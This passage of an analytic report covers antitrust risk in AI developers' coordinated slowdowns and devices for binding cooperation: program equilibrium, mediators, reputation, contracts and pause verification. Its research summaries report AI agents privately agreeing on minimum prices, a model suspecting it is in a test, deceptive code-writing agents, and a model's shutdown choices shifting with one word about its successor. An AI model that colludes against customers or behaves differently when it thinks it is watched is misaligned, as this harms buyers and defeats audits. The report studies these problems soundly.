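Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less.

The alleged agreement consists mostly of public statements. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each responded favourably to the essay on the day it was published. The plaintiffs also cite the joint statement that employees of AI companies had signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to a "shortcut" in which collective restraint replaces "individual accountability", but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to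 companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control, and argues that this is a reason not to leave safety to private agreements.

Rivals can reach an agreement in public, so making the statements publicly is no defence. But a chief executive who praises a proposal has not necessarily accepted a limit, and Altman asked for federal rules in his reply. The July statement also included a request for the government to act, and US law generally protects companies that lobby together. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove a loss unless they can show that the companies slowed down and that models were worse as a result.

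The case looks weak on the public evidence, but it supports Felstead's point about legal risk. The companies faced a federal lawsuit within a week, even though they had signed no known contract to slow down. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but favour safety talks with a different structure.

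A joint slowdown can be profitable even when there is no danger to avoid, so a company could want one without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Suppose developers A and B each earn $10 billion a year from customers and spend $6 billion of it on new models, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If both halve their spending, neither gains an advantage, and each keeps an extra $3 billion. Customers pay the same for worse models than they would otherwise have had, so the companies profit at their customers' expense, as they would by agreeing to fix subscription prices.

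Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive, since its firms gain from pacing only if racing is dangerous enough. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether better AI systems attract new spending or mostly move customers from one developer to another. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters can take that as an assurance that restraint won't ruin a company, while critics can take it to mean that the plan's purpose is to protect commercial advantage.

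Anthropic promised to give evaluators access before its rivals had to do the same, which counts in its favour. A limit that applies only to the most advanced models would also give developers further behind a chance to catch up. A licence that cost every developer $100 million would instead favour the leaders, who could afford it most easily. The objection is therefore stronger against the licence than against the limit.

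The venture capitalist David Sacks has accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. The journalist Jeremy Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the worry that rules would hold back the whole industry, but not the charge that they would favour the companies already leading it.

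Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. A company that mainly wanted to save on research would have little use for a short pause that it had to justify. The law would still need reviewers who could judge the danger independently of the companies.

### Shared pricing software and separate agents

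In pricing cases, having to prove an agreement often protects sellers at the expense of buyers. In October 2025, New York and California adopted laws that make shared pricing software easier to challenge.

New York's law bars residential landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords, if they know or recklessly ignore what the software does. Using the software is itself the offence, so it matters much less whether the landlords ever dealt with each other.

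California's law covers every industry, but in most cases a violation still requires an agreement. The law applies to any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Sellers may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and nobody may coerce a seller into following its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because a complaint must make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

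These laws fit cases like RealPage's better than the ones in most pricing experiments. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, each seller trains its own Q-learning program, so the sellers share no software. Fish and colleagues' experiment is a harder case because both sellers use GPT-4. A language model that sets prices for both sellers using each other's past prices might count as a common pricing algorithm under California's law. Even then, the sellers would be liable under that law only if they had agreed to something or someone had coerced a seller.

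The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" even where companies have made no agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of a petrol additive. The companies had separately adopted practices that made it easier to avoid competing on price, such as announcing increases well in advance. The court required evidence that a company had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason of its own. A shopkeeper who tells an AI agent to maximise long-run profit has an obvious business reason, and may not know that the agent will keep prices high.

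Competition law may be easier to apply to agents that talk to each other. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Similar messages between human sales managers would be strong evidence of a crime, and their employers would normally be liable. It is less clear whether a court would treat an agreement between AI agents as one between their owners, who had no meeting of minds. An owner who read the messages and left the agent running would be in a much weaker legal position than one who didn't know about them.

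EU law also lets sellers adapt independently to each other's prices. But it forbids dominant companies from charging unfair prices and can treat several companies as jointly dominant, so in theory the Commission could act against the high prices themselves. US antitrust law has no general ban on high prices.

Lawmakers could bring more pricing agents under competition law by dropping the requirement of an agreement. If they dropped it for output as well as prices, they would also make AI developers liable for slowing down, even if each did so only because it saw the others slowing down. A law that covered only prices would avoid this problem.

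## Ways to make cooperation binding

Even a lawful promise to hold back is unreliable if the firm gains by breaking it. In the first test-or-ship table, each firm gets 3 if both test, but a firm that ships while the other tests gets 5. Repeated dealing can remove this temptation if the firms are patient and can see each other's choices. Game theorists have also designed devices that can work in a single round by letting a player make its choice depend on its rival's.

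### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B each submit a computer program that chooses between testing and shipping on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a program that makes cooperation possible in this setting. In the test-or-ship game, it would test if the other program is identical to it and ship otherwise.

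If both firms submit this program, the two texts match, so both firms test and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program detects the difference and ships, which leaves B with at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. The threat resembles a grim trigger, but the punishment comes in the same round as the defection, so the firms don't need to be patient or expect to interact again.

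Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem, which shows that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the minimum it could secure against the others. Like repetition, then, the device makes cooperation possible without ruling out worse outcomes. For example, two programs that always ship are also in equilibrium.

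Exact copying is also fragile. If one of A's engineers adds a space to the code, the programs no longer match and both firms ship, even though each program was written to cooperate with a copy of itself. Companies that write their own software would rarely submit identical text.

A more robust program would respond to what its rival does, however the rival's code is written. It could run the rival's program and copy the result, but if the rival's program starts by doing the same, neither ever finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple fix. In 1% of cases the program tests without running the rival's program, and in the other 99% it runs the rival's program and copies its choice. If firms A and B both use such programs, A's runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on until the 1% case comes up, after 99 nested runs on average. The innermost program tests, and each program outside it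 copies that choice, so both firms test.

A rival that always ships gets 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04 instead of 3. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Other researchers have proposed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the rival will. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two designs also cooperate with each other, so firms need not agree on which to use.

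With three firms, each program has two rivals to simulate, and each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. A program could simulate one rival at random, but if that rival ships, the program can't tell whether the rival is cheating or punishing the third firm. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines when the simulations stop. The paper also proves that without a shared list, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

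### Agents that are hidden or hard to read

All these programs need access to the code that will actually make the choice. AI companies keep their best models secret, and a company that gave a rival a copy to run would be giving away its product. A company could also show its rival one program and run another.

Access may not be enough if the agent is a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. Simulating the agent doesn't require understanding the network, but it works only if the agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. Perrault and Wilder (2026) found in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that one model, GLM 5.3, said it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of a sample of its responses. An agent that could tell a simulation from reality might cooperate in the simulation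 and then defect in reality.

Language models could also read a rival's code and predict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, as the simulation-based program does.

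Suppose A tests only if its reader predicts that B will test, and the reader is right with probability *r*. B expects 3*r* from a program that tests and 5 − 4*r* from one that ships, so B does better by testing if *r* is above 71%. An accuracy of 88% would be enough, but B could write code designed to mislead the reader. In the researchers' repeated games, agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But all the agents ran on the same model, so the result is only weak evidence about how well a stronger model could deceive a weaker one.

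Players could instead publish their strategies in plain language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), nine written strategies took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each strategy implied. Strategies that shared only with cooperative partners generally did best. The game favoured these strategies because receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one.

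Two of the conditional strategies nevertheless refused to share with each other. One punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who would exploit the generous. The judge also applied whatever a strategy's text said, so the text always matched the behavior, whereas a company's public description of its agent might not match what the agent does.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, and it works the same way in the test-or-ship game. If both firms delegate, the mediator tests for both, but if only one does, it ships for that firm.

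| | B tests | B ships | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A ships** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating never leaves A worse off than testing or shipping, and it leaves A strictly better off if B also delegates. A doesn't have to trust B, because the mediator won't test for A unless it also tests for B. Neither firm has to read the other's code. But both firms shipping is still an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by delegating if its rival ships.

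The mediator must control the decision completely. If A could delegate and then secretly ship anyway, it would get 5, so a mediator for AI developers would need the power to block a release. Its plan must also suit the players. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, some agents refused to delegate, either because the plan didn't serve them or because they could exploit the agents that had delegated. They fixed this by adding each agent's own incentives to the mediator's training.

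*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) also found that mediation held up well under attack. Eighteen selfish agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen compared eight conditions over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 disruptive agents, and mediation was the most resilient. They then repeatedly rewrote the disruptive agents' instructions to find the strongest attack, which cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3% but did not stop trade. The simulation software acted as mediator, so nobody could bribe it or question its neutrality.

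### Mediating the choice of agents

Owners choose their agents before the agents meet, and those choices can also form a dilemma. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) proposes mediating these choices. In its example, two owners need agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves the deal but shifts bargaining power towards owner 2.

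| Agents | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Equilibrium if the platform bans the tool: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both owners would do better with strong models and no tool than in the original equilibrium, but each gains by deviating. Banning the tool raises the total payoff but does not lead the owners to choose strong models. It also leaves owner 2 slightly worse off, so owner 2 would not agree to the ban without compensation.

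A mediator can change owners' incentives without restricting which models they use. Madmon and Tennenholtz used records of bargaining between 13 language models to work out which ones two selfish owners would choose. If a platform recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to owners who both followed the recommendation, the total payoff would rise by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total payoff. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models would raise the total payoff by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one older Gemini model. If that model were available, the owners might settle on a worse outcome than they would without restrictions.

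The mediator has to know how every pair of agents would perform, and a small mistake in the list of permitted models could make outcomes worse. A platform that sells its own models would also have a motive to recommend them even when they weren't best for its users. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that poorly designed intervention can discourage innovation and that some owners may lose, and they call for ways to tell when mediation is worthwhile.

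### Reputation when agents can be copied

Reputation can discourage cheating, as repeated dealing does, even among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. An agent that cheats one partner loses the trust of others who see its record. This works only if the record stays with the agent, and if the agent or its owner cares about what happens later.

Both conditions are doubtful for software agents. Suppose agents play the test-or-ship game with a new partner every month, and partners trust any agent with a clean record. An owner whose agent cooperates gets 3 a month. An owner who cheats every month, and each time replaces the agent with a copy under a new name, gets 5 minus the cost of the replacement. Cheating is therefore more profitable if a replacement costs less than 2. Partners could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but that would also shut out honest ones. An owner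 can also put a different model behind a trusted name, so the old record no longer describes the agent.

Attaching the record to the owner would remove much of this problem, since a company is harder to replace than an agent. Partners would then need a reliable way to link each agent to its owner. One company's record might also cover thousands of agents with different instructions.

It is less clear whether agents themselves care about their future reputations. Perrault and Wilder put language models in an imaginary economy where each earned credits for tasks and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. A model chose how to divide tasks and credits between itself and another model. The researchers sometimes called the other model a "continuation" of the first and sometimes a "fork". Only the word differed, since the other model shared the first one's entire history in both cases.

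GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give its "continuation" 10,000 extra credits, but it almost never did so for a "fork". If one word can change which future versions a model treats as itself, threats to its future reputation may have unpredictable effects.

When the researchers said that a model's future partners would see its choices, Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to others. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, mostly because it already valued other models' credits as much as its own. The researchers also told the models that they were being evaluated over many runs and scored on their average credits. Fable then favoured its own copies over other models, while Sol and GLM became less generous overall. Perrault and Wilder warn that the framing of a task can easily change how current models behave, so these patterns may not carry over to real markets.

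### Comparing the devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models. A contract attaches payments to choices. If a firm that ships alone has to pay 2.5 to the firm that tested, it is left with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both tested. A firm that tests alone also gets 2.5, more than the 1 it would get if both shipped. Testing is then better whatever the rival does. The contract therefore makes testing together an equilibrium and removes the one in which both ship, but only if both firms sign it.

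The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the traveller's dilemma, each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, as in the earlier example of two agents choosing the quality of a service. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. They played in every combination, and each was instructed to maximise its own points.

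In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Device | Average with all six models | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
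| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every device in the table can in principle sustain full cooperation, so the gaps in the results reflect how well the models used the devices. Contracts beat mediation in the mixed group partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Selection made such models rare, which removed most of the difference between contracts and mediation.

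Without any device to make cooperation binding, selection had the opposite effect and drove out the more cooperative models. Competition between owners to have the best-performing agent can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on the rules the agents face.

Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and its effects contradicted theory. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated less when they had more information about their partners' past partners. A higher chance of further rounds should have made a good reputation more valuable, but it reduced cooperation too. The models seem not to have treated a good record as a reason to cooperate. Better models or simpler rules about whom to trust might change this.

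The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Enforcement was automatic, so the mediator always followed its plan and every payment arrived. The experiment shows that language models can use binding devices when they exist, but it doesn't test the harder task of building devices that selfish companies can't evade. It also didn't include programs that read each other's code.

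### Commitments that clash

Binding commitments can prevent agreement as well as secure it. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. One is committed to rejecting anything under $60, and the other to rejecting anything under $50. Each commitment protects its owner from exploitation, but no split of the $100 satisfies both.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily help AI agents cooperate. The agents would have to bargain again to choose a common standard of fairness, because each standard favours one side. The article suggests that developers agree on compatible standards early, while they still don't know which ones would favour them. Developers could also build a single system together, which would avoid the conflict but reduce competition.

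### Checking a joint pause

Rival AI companies could each agree to pause training for as long as the others do. No neutral software controls their data centres to enforce this, so the agreement depends on measuring what each company does, starting with its use of computing power. Training a frontier model occupies large numbers of chips for weeks or months, and leaves traces in electricity use and in the operator's records. But the same chips can also run models for customers, so an inspector needs to know what the chips are doing as well as how many are running.

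A tighter limit requires more precise measurement. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the common rule allows each lab to use only 0.06% of its computing power for capability research. An inspector who could measure that share only to within one percentage point might miss a lab that used 1%, nearly 17 times the limit. A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than such a low limit, because a violation would be much bigger.

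Computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress because better methods let a developer get more capability from the same chips. A fixed limit on computing would gradually allow more dangerous models, so inspectors would have to test internal models as well. This testing could also shorten the deployment lag.

An audit can show that the systems an auditor examined followed the rules at the time. It is much weaker evidence that a company has no other models or rented data centres elsewhere. Audit evidence would be weaker still if models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Auditors under the White House Accord will not check speed, because the accord sets no limit on it.

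Penalties can make up for imperfect detection. In the first test-or-ship table, a firm gains 2 by shipping alone. If inspectors catch a violation only a quarter of the time, the fine must be more than 8 to deter it. If they also wrongly accuse an honest firm 5% of the time, the fine must be more than 10, because honest firms may be fined too. At a fine of 10, false accusations would cost an honest firm 0.5 a month on average, which would still leave it better off than if everyone shipped. However, a fine can't exceed what a company is able to pay.

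Companies could also limit the damage from cheating by slowing down in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, where neither side wants to dismantle most of its warheads before the other has begun. Suppose companies A and B each run ten training clusters. A shuts one down, B checks this and shuts one down too, and they continue in turn, so neither is ever more than one cluster behind. Each side must be able to verify the other's steps, and at every point both must prefer to continue. In some games no such sequence exists, and it can be very hard to work out whether one does.

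### A rule for everyone

A pledge changes what rivals expect a company to do. In the stag-hunt version of the test-or-ship game, a firm does better by testing if its rival is likely enough to test, so a believable pledge from the rival can persuade it to test. An enforced rule changes the firm's payoffs, and a large enough fine for shipping makes testing the better choice even for a firm that is sure its rival will ship. The firms then no longer need to trust each other.

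A rule also covers companies that would never have made the pledge. If companies A and B agree to test but C ships without testing, customers may move to C, and the agreement may collapse. A company also cannot drop a law the way Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

A rule still works only if inspectors can measure what it limits and the government is willing to impose the penalty. A national law may not reach foreign developers, so companies that obey it could face the same problem as companies in C's market. Governments would then need to verify each other's enforcement, which is likely to be harder than inspecting a company that wants permission to operate.

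### The same devices in a cartel

All of these devices can also keep prices high. Each of the two sellers of AI subscriptions could submit a program that charges the monopoly price of $6 if the rival's program is identical and the competitive price of $4 otherwise. A mediator could set the price at $6 for both sellers if both sign up, and at $4 for a seller that signs up alone. Sellers could also check each other's sales, as the vitamin manufacturers did, or refuse to deal with anyone known for cutting prices.

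Some commitments of this kind look friendly to customers. A shop that promises to match any lower price gives rivals no reason to undercut it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do. AI agents could carry out more complicated conditional plans. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that the technology that improves pricing can also help sellers coordinate tacitly.

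Courts will not enforce a contract to fix prices, but programs and mediators can work without a court, so they could hold a cartel together. However, if sellers can read each other's programs, a regulator may be able to read them too. A program that charges $6 only when it finds an exact copy of itself would be much stronger evidence of a scheme than matching prices alone.
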